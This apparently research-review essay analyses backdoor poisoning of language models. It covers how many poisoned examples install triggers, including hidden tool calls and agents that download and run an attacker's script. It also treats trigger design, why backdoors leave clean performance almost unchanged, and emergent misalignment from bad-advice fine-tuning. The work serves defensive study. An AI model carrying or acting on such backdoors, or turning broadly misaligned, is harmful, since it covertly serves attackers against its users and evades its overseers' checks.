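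*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a similar constant with an even simpler payload. Its poisoned examples paired a harmful request ending in a trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure". With more than about 50 such examples, models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters gave that answer almost every time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 10,000. The trigger could be a common word ("make") or a rare one ("xylophone").

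### Harder payloads

All of these payloads are easy because a pretrained model can already write German and say "Sure", and gibberish takes no skill. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and later work suggests that they do.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, with a hidden tool call as the payload. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. No run reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. This confirms that the count matters more than the fraction, but the count needed is about 20 times as high as for "Sure".

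In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an even more demanding payload, a command that downloads and runs a script from an attacker's server. They poisoned the pretraining text of models that later became command-line agents. After three further stages of clean training, they measured success as the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With 250 poisoned documents, success was 0% for every model they tested at that dose. With 50,000 and a rare string of punctuation as the trigger, it was 0.6% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 20.8% in one with 1.7 billion.

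These figures limit the 250-document result but don't contradict it. Hu and colleagues measured a backdoor that had to survive later training, so their dose covers keeping the behaviour as well as learning it. Each low-dose figure also comes from a single run, and runs varied a lot. At the highest dose, 0.1% of the training text, success ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three 4-billion-parameter models with the same recipe.

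The wording of the poison mattered as much as the amount. One version showed the behaviour in example conversations, and another described it in ordinary prose, as if documenting how such systems work. With 0.1% of the text poisoned in each case and file paths containing the word "anthropic" as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agents reached 3.2% success with the conversations and 92.7% with the prose. Measured as the average success of a single attempt, the prose result was 50.9%.

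### Compound and pattern triggers

The file-path trigger is a pattern rather than a fixed string. After the first stage of clean training, in the 4-billion-parameter models trained on prose, it worked on 92.0% of prompts with paths that never appeared in the poison and 92.2% of prompts with paths that did. At the same dose, the fixed string of punctuation worked on only 10.5% by the end of training, so a more general trigger can apparently be easier to install. Part of the difference may come from the test prompts. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where running a downloaded script is natural, while the punctuation appeared in unrelated tasks.

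Triggers with several parts also need training examples in which the trigger is incomplete. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) combines two conditions: the input must start with "cf" and must be longer than a set length. The training data include all four combinations, with a malicious answer when both conditions are met and benign answers for the other three. Without careful sampling near the length threshold, the model can rely too heavily on "cf" and may not learn the length condition properly. With that sampling, the attack success rate was almost perfect. Counting only the malicious examples would therefore miss most of what taught the network to require both conditions.

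*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) compares how many examples an attacker needs to teach a model a trigger condition with how many a defender needs to learn the same condition from correctly labelled examples. The condition is that all of k strings are present, with k from 1 to 10. At every k, the attacker's median was either equal to the defender's or one step lower, on a scale whose steps are roughly threefold. If this holds more widely, the part of the dose that teaches the trigger condition is close to the number of examples needed to learn that condition by ordinary means.

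### Trigger strength

In images and other numerical data, an attacker can often use fewer poisoned examples if the trigger is more visible. *Backdoor Learning Curves* introduced a way to study such trade-offs by treating the dose as continuous. It trains a classifier on the clean loss plus β times the loss on poisoned examples, and raises β from 0 to 1. The learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test inputs falls as β rises. Its slope at β = 0 measures how readily the classifier starts to learn the backdoor. The formula θ = −(2/π) arctan(slope) converts this slope to a scale from −1 to 1, where values near 0 mean that the classifier hardly learns the backdoor. In experiments, image classifiers learned the backdoor faster with more poison, larger triggers and less regularization (the penalty that keeps a model simple).

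Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, solved a small model of the trade-off exactly. The clean data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves those points a distance α in the direction of the trigger, and gives them the other label. The classifier is

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

where w·x is an ordinary linear classifier and the squared term is a single neuron that responds to the direction u. (This β is a trained weight, unrelated to the one in the learning curves.) Training minimises squared error.

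Suppose first that the squared term is absent, so the classifier cannot learn a new feature. The poisoned points shift the linear weights by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger moves a test point a distance α in the same direction, so the classifier's output on that point changes by an amount proportional to πα². The attack stays equally successful only if πα² is constant, so the trigger strength α must scale as π^(−1/2).

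Now suppose the neuron points in the trigger direction, as it roughly would after learning. For small amounts of poison, training gives β a size proportional to πα². The squared feature is about α² on a triggered point, so the output shifts in proportion to πα⁴. The required trigger strength therefore grows only as π^(−1/4). With 100 times fewer poisoned examples, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong without feature learning, but only about 3.2 times as strong with it.

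Feature learning can greatly increase the attack success rate. On data with the statistics of MNIST digits, with a poison fraction of 1% and a trigger strength of 1, the rate was 97% with feature learning and 15% without. In both cases, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to the square of the poison fraction, π². Some triggered points stay on the original side of the boundary however strong the trigger is, so the success rate has a ceiling below 100%. Feature learning does not raise this ceiling when the poison fraction is small. The ceiling is about 98.5% when the clean classes are separable with 93% accuracy.

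The model does not predict a near-constant count, although Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for one. At a fixed trigger strength, success depends on the fraction π, so the number of poisoned examples must grow in proportion to the dataset. Between the smallest and largest models of Souly and colleagues, the dataset grows 22-fold. Keeping the count constant over that range would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong with feature learning and 4.7 times as strong without it, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. A larger network might represent that trigger more strongly, but the theory does not include network size. Seddik and Seddik also tested fractions of 1% to 36%, which are thousands of times higher than those in the pretraining experiments.

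Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, asked what happens when the attacker can choose any trigger strength for the training data but has to use a fixed, weaker trigger later. A sticker on a road sign, for example, can only be so large. In their simplest case, the weight that a linear classifier gives to the trigger direction is

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C do not depend on α. This rises at first, peaks at α = √(B/C), and then falls towards zero. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight is enough, and that small weight has little effect on a weaker trigger at test time. They saw the same peak in ResNet-18 with 5% of its training images poisoned.

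The two theories agree once we allow for this difference in set-up. Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength α in training and testing, so the effect on a test point is α times the weight, or Aα²/(B + Cα²), which rises steadily towards a limit as α grows. Both theories also imply that the most effective triggers lie in directions where clean data vary least, because clean inputs rarely resemble such triggers. Seddik and Seddik's text mistakenly says the opposite, but their formula for trigger strength divides by the variance.

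### When the trigger occurs by chance

The 64-bit example shows how much this rarity matters. Suppose that its clean inputs no longer exclude the trigger pattern. A million of them then contain about 3,906 chance occurrences of the trigger, or one in 256, all with a correct output of 0. If we add 250 poisoned examples with a correct output of √2, the best the network can do on triggered inputs is to predict the average:

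√2 × 250 / (250 + 3,906) ≈ 0.06 × √2

The fitted output is only 6% of the payload. Installing the gate here lowers the total expected loss on the training set by only 15 nats, compared with 250 nats when clean inputs exclude the pattern. If we apply the learning-curve method by refitting the output weight at each β, θ is about 0.08, close to the value for a classifier that does not learn the backdoor.

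If the trigger occurs by chance in a fraction q of n clean inputs, the fitted output is N/(N + qn) of the payload. Reaching 90% takes N = 9qn poisoned examples, about 35,000 in this case, so the required dose is a constant fraction of the clean data. It becomes a constant number of examples only when qn is small compared with N. In the next table, N stays at 250 and the trigger gets longer, so it occurs by chance less often.

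| Bits in the trigger | Chance occurrences per million clean inputs | Share of payload, 1 million clean inputs | Share of payload, 100 million clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,906 | 6.0% | 0.06% |
| 12 | 244 | 50.6% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 15 | 94.2% | 14.1% |
| 20 | 1 | 99.6% | 72.4% |
| 32 | less than 0.001 | 100% | 100% |

Longer and more complicated triggers need a smaller dose. An 8-bit trigger needs fewer parameters than a 32-bit one but a far larger dose, because it often appears in clean data without the behaviour. The constant count found in language models therefore depends on the trigger being rare in clean data, as a made-up string or three Latin words will always be. Tan and colleagues' trigger is probably rare too, because although "make" is a common word, it seldom comes at the very end of a request. But if the trigger is a condition such as "the user is asking about medicine",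 and the clean data contain many medical questions with good answers, a fixed number of bad answers will have less and less effect as the dataset grows.

### Separating the gate from the rest

Chance occurrences of the trigger in clean data affect its salience, or how clearly it stands out from that data. The dose depends on this salience and on the payload, the gate and the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). A single number does not show how much each factor contributes.

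*SilentCall* gives the clearest evidence on which examples the gate and the payload each need. When the runs had too few benign examples for the amount of poison, the models still learned the hidden tool call but also made it on untriggered prompts, at double-digit rates, which put them partway to the always-on policy. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples at any level of benign data, so the poisoned examples seem to have taught mainly the payload, and the benign ones the gate. A dose that counts only poisoned examples therefore leaves out much of the data needed to make the behaviour conditional. The fine-tuning doses for harmful requests also leave this data out, because Souly and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both matched every poisoned example with an untriggered harmful request that was refused.

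A dose may also be the number of examples needed to install a simpler gate than the intended one. Lelle's adapters learned to respond to almost any "RFC" reference, with an average success rate of 96%, but responded to similar citations of other standards only 17% of the time. A Llama model trained on the same poison responded to nearly any prefix beginning with "per". The 25 examples used for these backdoors were enough to install a detector for one word. A detector for the full citation would presumably have needed more examples, including near-triggers with ordinary answers.

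The payload can change the success rate even when the dose and the gate stay the same. Above Tan and colleagues' threshold of 50 examples, some models output "Sure" almost every time and went on to write harmful text in up to about 80% of cases, while GPT-3.5 tended to output "Sure" and stop. A dose large enough to produce "Sure" also produced harmful answers only in models that already tended to continue.

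When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate 16-fold, the dose needed for 80% success fell from 90 poisoned examples to 20. In Llama, 20 poisoned examples could install the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, but at the end it took 100 or more. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, poisoning at the end did not work at all. The trigger and payload were the same in each comparison, so these differences in dose do not measure the complexity of the policy.

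Model size has less consistent effects. Souly and colleagues and Tan and colleagues found almost no effect, but in Lelle's experiments the larger model needed fewer examples to learn the same condition. With five examples, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 58% success, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model was still at 0%.

In principle, a learner can need far fewer examples than gradient descent uses. In the 64-bit example, suppose the bits outside the trigger are random and the learner knows which inputs are poisoned. After ten poisoned examples, the chance that any of the other 56 bits has been 1 every time is about 5%, so the learner can almost certainly identify the trigger. Most of a dose of 250 would then be needed because poisoned examples are hard to pick out and because of the way training updates the weights. Statistical learning theory gives a separate reason to expect the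 number of poisoned examples needed to be nearly constant, based on the volume of weights that fit the data about equally well.

The most useful comparison would be with the dose for the always-on policy, using the same payload and optimiser. If a model needed 900 examples to learn to make the hidden tool call everywhere and 1,000 to learn to make it only after a trigger, the gate would account for at most a tenth of the dose, not counting the benign examples. Even this corrected dose applies only when the training data reward the payload. A conditional policy that emerged without any triggered examples would have a dose of zero, however complicated its gate. Whether training would keep such a policy depends on how the policy affects the loss on ordinary inputs.

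## The loss penalty on ordinary inputs

The clean-loss penalty measures how much a conditional policy interferes with the ordinary task:

penalty = clean loss of the conditional model − clean loss of its twin

The twin has the same architecture, training recipe and random seeds, but no poison in its training data. Even a penalty of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 100 million nats over 100 billion training tokens. But a researcher has to detect that penalty as a 0.001-nat difference in average loss, amid noise from everything else that differs between the two training runs.

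### Accuracy, log-loss and noise

Most published comparisons use accuracy. For instance, Khilar describes a stealthy backdoor as one that leaves accuracy unchanged. But accuracy misses a lot, because it changes only when a different answer becomes the most probable. If a backdoor lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.55 on every question, log-loss rises by 0.087 nats while accuracy stays the same.

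Log-loss reflects such changes, but it also varies between training runs that use the same recipe. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats across five seeds for a model with 50 million parameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 nats for a 300-million-parameter model trained on much less text. With k independent pairs of poisoned and clean models, the standard error of the penalty is the seed standard deviation times √(2/k). Detecting a penalty of 0.0039 nats at two standard errors would therefore take 4 pairs with the first standard deviation and 36 with the second.

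Sharing seeds between the twins may help less than hoped. In the 300-million-parameter model, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data produced nearly as much variation (0.0076 and 0.0072) as changing both. A small disturbance seems to be enough to cause this variation, so poison may cause it even when the twins share both seeds. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its 124-million-parameter runs with both seeds fixed and matched effective learning rates stayed within 0.0026 of each other on average, compared with more than 0.01 for runs with different seeds.

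Accuracy comparisons have a noise floor too. The usual error bar covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as that uncertainty. Repeating a large training run is expensive, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise from the last few saved checkpoints of a single run.

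### The penalty in the 64-bit example

The twin here is the benign network. When clean inputs exclude the trigger pattern, the two networks give the same outputs on all of them and the penalty is zero. If clean inputs are uniform over all 64-bit strings, the conditional network's loss is 1 nat higher on the one string in 256 that contains the pattern, so the penalty is 1/256 ≈ 0.0039 nats per example. The always-on policy has a penalty of 1 nat, so the gate still removes 99.6% of the penalty the payload would otherwise add on clean data.

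About 3,000 test strings would be enough to detect the loss penalty of 0.0039 at two standard errors, because the two networks differ on only some strings and agree exactly on the rest. The same penalty is much harder to detect in a language model, because retraining slightly changes nearly every prediction.

A slightly loose gate raises the loss about as much as chance triggers do. Suppose that clean inputs exclude the pattern but the bias is −6.5 instead of −7.5, with the output weight adjusted to keep the full payload. The unit then also fires on strings that match seven of the eight bits, with an output of √2/3. This adds 1/9 nat to the loss on about 3% of clean inputs, for an average penalty of 0.0035 nats.

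### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when a backdoor can be added without making a classifier worse on clean data. They consider a learner that chooses from a class H of two-label classifiers. One of these, h\*, labels all clean data correctly. The attacker takes inputs with one label, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true label, and relabels them. The learner picks any classifier in H with the lowest training error.

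The memorization capacity is the largest number of disjoint, non-empty sets of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way, with one label per set, while still agreeing with h\* on clean data with probability 1. Since both labels must be possible for each set, the sets must have zero probability in clean data. The capacity can't exceed the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way.

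Their first theorem shows that a backdoor exists if the hypothesis class H can memorize at least one set of triggered inputs. How many poisoned examples are enough depends on the VC dimension of H and the tolerated failure rates, but not on the amount of clean data, which is similar to the 250-document result. If H has a memorization capacity of k, it allows k backdoors at once.

A two-input linear classifier can learn to respond to a trigger with no penalty on clean inputs. Let every clean input have the form (x₁, 0), with x₁ between −R and R, and let its label be the sign of x₁. The classifier outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Because x₂ is always 0 on clean data, w₂ can take any value without affecting the output there. If the trigger sets x₂ to 1, then w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2R make the output positive on every triggered input, and changing w₂ to −2R makes it negative. More generally, if clean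 data occupy only s of d dimensions, linear classifiers can memorize at least d − s sets.

The second theorem is the converse: if the capacity for triggered inputs is zero, no attack can succeed. But Manoj and Blum count an attack as successful only if some classifier in H fits the clean and poisoned examples perfectly and the attack works however much clean data the learner has. With enough clean data, the learner's clean error becomes arbitrarily small, so an attack can succeed only if the triggered inputs have zero probability. The converse therefore rules out backdoors with no penalty on clean inputs, but still allows ones with a small penalty. In the 64-bit example with uniform inputs, every string has some probability and the capacity is zero, yet the conditional network exists, with a penalty of 0.0039 nats.

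### Why a small dose barely changes clean performance

Even where a penalty exists, it can shrink much faster than the poison fraction π. Suppose the twin's weights are at a minimum of the clean loss, where the slope is zero. Moving them a small distance then raises the loss in proportion to the square of that distance. A small π moves the weights by an amount proportional to π, so the penalty is proportional to π², while the output on triggered inputs changes in proportion to π.

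The 64-bit example with uniform inputs behaves in this way. With 250 poisoned examples and a million clean ones, the fitted output is 6% of the payload and the penalty is 0.000014 nats. Doubling the poisoned examples to 500 nearly doubles the output, to 11% of the payload, and raises the penalty about 3.6-fold.

Seddik and Seddik proved the corresponding result for accuracy in their quadratic-neuron model. Without poison, the accuracy is Φ(S), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and S is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint, measured in noise standard deviations. A little poison moves the outputs for one clean class towards the boundary and those for the other away from it by the same amount. To first order, one class gains as much accuracy as the other loses, so the overall change is only a term in π². The attack success rate has no such cancellation. With a clean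 accuracy of 93% and a trigger five noise standard deviations long, their formula implies that the first 0.1% of poison adds about 8 percentage points to the success rate.

If the loss penalty also scaled with π² in language models, the penalty from a fixed number of poisoned documents would soon become too small to detect as training sets grew. The poison fraction fell 22-fold between the smallest and largest models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch, so the penalty would fall by a factor of nearly 500. But this scaling may not hold, because language models usually stop training before they reach a minimum, when the slope of the loss isn't yet zero. The result also doesn't establish how large the coefficient of π² is in a real network.

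### Measured penalties in language models

The 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch can't show whether there is a loss penalty on ordinary inputs, because each was trained on at least 100 poisoned documents and none had an otherwise identical clean model for comparison. Their Pythia experiment did have a clean model for comparison, the original Pythia. The poisoned model shared the original's training for 142,000 steps, then had 5 poisoned steps and 995 clean ones.

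Hu and colleagues compared their poisoned models with unpoisoned ones at all three sizes. Masiak and colleagues had matching clean versions of their adapters. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model with and without a backdoor. Models of this type write by filling in masked words in several passes.

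| Study | Model | Clean measure | Without backdoor | With backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Mean accuracy, eight benchmarks | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Mean accuracy, five benchmarks | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| Masiak and colleagues | Gemma-2-2b, nine-layer adapters | Answer quality, 1 to 5 | 3.14 | 3.15 |
| Cao and colleagues | LLaDA, 8 billion | Share of answers judged good | 85.3% | 82.0% |

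None of these comparisons measures log-loss on clean text, so they could not have detected a penalty of a few thousandths of a nat. They can rule out only fairly large penalties.

On single benchmarks, the poisoned Pythia model scored between 1.0 point lower and 0.6 points higher than the original. The largest gap was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where re-evaluating the original model had given a score 1.5 points away from the published one. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) provides a fair comparison for models that share most of their training. It repeated the last 10% of a run three times on different data, and scores on single benchmarks varied by up to 1.7 points, although their average had a standard deviation of only 0.1.

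For their figure, Hu and colleagues averaged several poisoned models but used only one clean run. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the benchmark average of a 3-billion-parameter model ranged from 54.0 to 54.5 across three seeds. If the noise was similar in Hu and colleagues' models, they would have missed a real loss of less than about half a point. After training as command-line agents, their 4-billion-parameter poisoned models did better than the clean one at choosing the first word of a command (67.2% against 64.6%) and slightly worse at producing the whole command (11.5% against 11.9%).

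Only Cao and colleagues found a visible penalty. Their 139-million-parameter model, trained from scratch with 0.1% poison, kept 87% of the clean model's performance on a measure that uses GPT-2 Large to score generated text. Their attack changes the masking procedure used in training as well as the data, so some of the drop may come from the changed masking. Installing a policy clumsily can harm clean performance regardless of what the policy is, as the sparsest edit of ResNet-18 did.

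### Whether no penalty means no complexity cost

A network with spare capacity can learn a complicated rule without performing worse on clean data, so these results don't show that the condition adds almost no complexity. In the 64-bit example, the conditional network needs ten non-zero parameters and the benign one needs none, yet the loss penalty is zero when clean inputs exclude the pattern.

Another of Manoj and Blum's examples makes the same point with a different measure of complexity. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the classifier may switch between the two labels at most d times along the interval. Flipping the label of a point inside a stretch with a single label takes two more switches, so if the true rule switches s times, the classifier can memorize at least (d − s)/2 extra points, rounded down. Each point has zero probability, so the clean penalty is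 zero even though the classifier switches more often.

A penalty should appear once capacity is scarce. Suppose the 64-bit network's ordinary task is to output √2 when a second set of eight bits are all 1, and the payload adds √2 to the ordinary output. With two units, the network can implement both rules without raising its loss on clean examples. If it has only one unit, devoting that unit to the trigger raises the loss by 0.0039 nats per clean example, because the network misses the ordinary pattern. Any other setting of the single unit that delivers the full payload also raises the clean loss.

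Manoj and Blum prove something similar for linear classifiers with a cap on the size of the weights. Suppose the cap is just high enough for the classifier to separate the clean data by a given margin, and the trigger moves an input by no more than that margin. To label an input correctly and its triggered version incorrectly, both with the required confidence, the classifier would need weights at least twice as large as the cap allows, so with enough clean and poisoned examples, it can't fit them all.

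Experiments on language models have barely tested the reply. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25. If scarce capacity produced a penalty, it should have been clearest in the smallest model, but benchmark averages stayed within a point of the clean model's at every size. The backdoor was also weaker in the smaller models. With the file-path trigger and the prose poison, the final success rate was 92.7% at 4 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. When capacity is scarce, training on mostly clean data may weaken the payload before it harms ordinary performance, which would lower the attack success rate without raising the clean loss. The later training stages could also explain the weaker backdoors, since Hu and colleagues suggest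 that larger models are better at retaining the association through those stages.

The image classifiers that Qi and colleagues attacked fit the reply better, because the compact MobileNet-V2 lost far more accuracy than VGG-16. But their method overwrote part of an already trained network, which does more damage when the network has less spare capacity. Training the behaviour in might have produced weights that did less harm.

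A proper test would shrink or compress a poisoned language model and an otherwise identical clean one by the same amount, raise the poison dose as needed to keep the attack success rate constant, and measure log-loss on ordinary inputs over several seeds. No one seems to have published such a test. If the loss penalty stayed at zero down to the smallest model that could still do the ordinary task, that would be much stronger evidence that the triggered behaviour adds almost no complexity.

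## Loss at a given weight norm: conditional against unconditional behaviour

Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The square root of that sum is the norm of the weights. If two policies fit the data equally well, weight decay favours the one with the smaller norm. We can therefore compare a conditional policy with an always-on one by measuring how low a loss each reaches at the same norm.

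Varma, Shah and colleagues used this idea in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) to explain why some small networks memorise their training data first and learn the general rule much later. They call a mechanism efficient if it produces large logits (the scores that a network converts into probabilities) with a small weight norm. Memorising needs a larger weight norm for every new example and the rule does not, so the rule should be more efficient above some critical dataset size. They predicted that a network that had learned the rule would go back to memorising if it was trained further on a dataset below that size, and their experiments confirmed this.

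### Efficiency and stability

Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda applied similar measures to the medical-advice experiment, first in the forum post *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy* and then in the conference paper *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Because they fine-tuned an existing model, they use the norm of the update, the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. An update is efficient if it reaches a low training loss at a small norm. To measure this, they scale a finished update by a range of factors and record the training loss at each norm.

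Stability describes how slowly the training loss rises when they add noise to the update:

x' = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here x is the update, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε is the noise level. If y is as long as x, so is the noisy update x', which means the noise changes the update's direction but not its length. With this scaling, a longer update also receives more noise at the same ε, so the two measures are not independent. The local learning coefficient is a related measure based on volume.

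Comparing policies by weight norm only works if the loss depends on the size of the network's outputs. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) explains that dividing all the weights by the same number can leave a classifier's errors unchanged, so a network can make equally few errors at an arbitrarily small norm. Cross-entropy, the log-loss used to train language models, meets this requirement because it rises as the outputs shrink towards zero.

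### Both measures in the 64-bit example

Suppose every training input contains the trigger, just as every question in the medical data was medical. The starting point is the all-zero benign network, so the update equals the finished weights. Rescaling the weights can change their norm without changing the function, so the comparison uses the scaling with the smallest norm for each policy.

The always-on policy needs a bias and an output weight whose product is √2. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, at 2√2 ≈ 2.8. The conditional policy does best with a bias of −7. Its input weights and bias have a squared norm of 8 + 49 = 57 before rescaling. After rescaling, the smallest sum of squares, including the output weight, is 2√2 × √57 ≈ 21.4.

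If a policy fits perfectly at a squared weight norm of R₀, shrinking all its weights to a squared norm of R gives an excess loss of (1 − R/R₀)² nats per triggered example. At R = 2.8, the always-on policy therefore has no excess loss, while the conditional policy has an excess loss of about 0.75 nats per triggered example.

A third policy needs an even smaller weight norm than the always-on policy. It gives the bias and the eight trigger weights the same positive value, so its output grows with each matching bit.

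| Policy | Squared norm for a perfect fit to triggered inputs | Excess loss on triggered inputs at ε = 0.05 | Excess loss per clean example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 21.4 | 0.082 nats | 0 |
| Always-on | 2.8 | 0.0014 nats | 1 nat |
| Graded | 0.94 | 0.0001 nats | 0.33 nats |

The noise here affects only the input weights and bias, because the output weight is a single number and has no direction perpendicular to it. The noise raises the conditional policy's loss about 58 times as much as the always-on policy's. Nearly all of this difference arises because the conditional policy's input weights and bias are larger and so receive more noise. In this example, stability therefore mostly measures the same thing as efficiency.

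The graded policy produces the full payload on triggered inputs, five ninths of it on a string with four matching bits, and one ninth on a string with none. When the training data contains no clean inputs, the fit with the smallest norm therefore produces a payload that fades as inputs become less like the training data. The last column of the table matters once clean examples are included, because both leaky policies then raise the training loss.

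### A model that gives bad advice only in medicine

After plain fine-tuning on the bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from narrow training data. According to the post, mixing in good advice from other domains did not reliably confine the behaviour to medicine. The model became generally misaligned even when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data. Misaligned answers to the general questions disappeared only at a dilution of 1 to 12, where the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

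Soligo and colleagues confined the misalignment to medicine by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's predicted probabilities are from another's. They had GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples as closely parallel ones in other domains, such as finance, with both good and bad answers. During training, they penalised any divergence from the original chat model on these examples. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, some models seemed misaligned only in medicine but became misaligned generally when the researchers scaled up the update. The comparison excludes such models.

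Each of the three matched pairs had one update trained with the penalty and one trained without it. In the first pair, both updates were steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to the model's internal activity on every input. The second pair were LoRA adapters of rank 1, and the third were LoRA adapters of rank 32. All the updates acted on layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

In every pair, the general version reached a lower training loss, and its loss rose less at any given noise level. Its training loss was lower even when each version was scaled to its own best norm, which was typically larger for the narrow version. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow steering vector and adapters all became generally misaligned, so further training in effect removed the gate. The conference paper also reports that general misalignment influences the model's predictions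 for pretraining text more than narrow misalignment does.

The general version changed the weights less but changed the model's behaviour more. Its KL divergence from the chat model was about twice the narrow version's, on both medical and general questions. The narrow version would therefore count as the smaller change if measured by the model's answers rather than its weights.

The penalty itself may explain some of these results. A commenter on the post pointed out that adding a second term to the loss usually worsens the fit to the first, so we should expect the penalised model to have a higher training loss whether or not its policy is conditional. This method might also have missed a better medicine-only solution. The narrow model's behaviour after the penalty was removed is better evidence that plain training favours the general policy. Some change was expected, but the model could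 have improved its fit while staying narrow, and it became generally misaligned instead.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such alternatives without a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including cyclic ones that repeatedly raise and lower the rate. No schedule produced a clearly better aligned model at a similar or lower training loss. This supports the idea that ordinary training rarely finds a narrow solution, although all the runs may have ended in the same region of weight space.

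### Why a gate could raise the loss

The general policy's lower training loss needs explaining, because a perfect "if medical" gate would have given the same answers to the training questions. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers suggested that the gate is imperfect and that cross-entropy penalises its misses heavily.

In a made-up example, an always-on model gives each bad answer a probability of 0.80, for a loss of −ln 0.80 ≈ 0.22 nats. A conditional model gives it 0.90 when its gate fires and 0.01 when the gate misses. If the gate misses 5% of the time, the conditional model has a higher average probability, about 0.86, but also a higher average loss, 0.33 nats. Its loss is lower than the always-on model's only if the gate misses less than about 2.6% of the time.

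Another commenter objected that language models easily recognise medical questions and could treat unclear cases as medical. That would produce some bad advice on related topics, but not the extreme answers that broadly misaligned models give to unrelated questions.

One reply to this objection was that uncertainty in the gate is enough to raise the loss. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, so a model that gives 95% probability to the bad-advice domain must leave some probability for a good answer. If good and bad answers had nothing in common, this hedging would add −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 nats to the loss for the whole answer. Nothing in the all-medical data rewards having a gate, so even this small disadvantage could decide whether the model learns one. The hypothesis implies that the narrow model is less confident in its bad advice when a question is less clearly medical, but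 the post does not test this.

The steering vector complicates both versions of the explanation. It is the same on every input, so it can't contain a gate. The narrow vector must work by pushing the model's activations in a direction that later layers turn into bad advice only in medical contexts. Any misses or hedging would have to come from how those layers respond.

Another reading starts from one commenter's experience that changing a model's personality takes less data and training time than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as answering well only when given a password. For a personality change, the model only has to learn what the outputs have in common, while for a condition it has to learn a correlation between inputs and outputs. The all-medical data contained no such correlation, because it had no examples in which the topic changed and the bad advice stopped. The commenter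 added that the distinction isn't sharp, since some personalities are themselves conditional.

### Limits and later challenges

In a talk on *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo said that the measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that the team had not validated them for prediction. Soligo and colleagues already knew which policy fine-tuning without a penalty selects when they measured its efficiency, whereas Varma and colleagues predicted new behaviour from efficiency and then observed it. To test whether the measures are predictive, researchers would need to measure both policies on a new dataset and predict which one fine-tuning without a penalty would select before anyone ran it.

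Several papers from 2026 question how general the underlying effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned consistently across random seeds. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, so early that stopping in time to prevent it would have left less than 90% of the task learned. Some of that difference may come from the test, whose questions about harm and safety are closer to medical advice than to code.

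The order in the coding runs doesn't refute the efficiency explanation, because in the networks that Varma and colleagues studied, the more efficient mechanism also took longer to learn. But the order does mean that we can't use efficiency to predict which policy a training run of a given length will end with.

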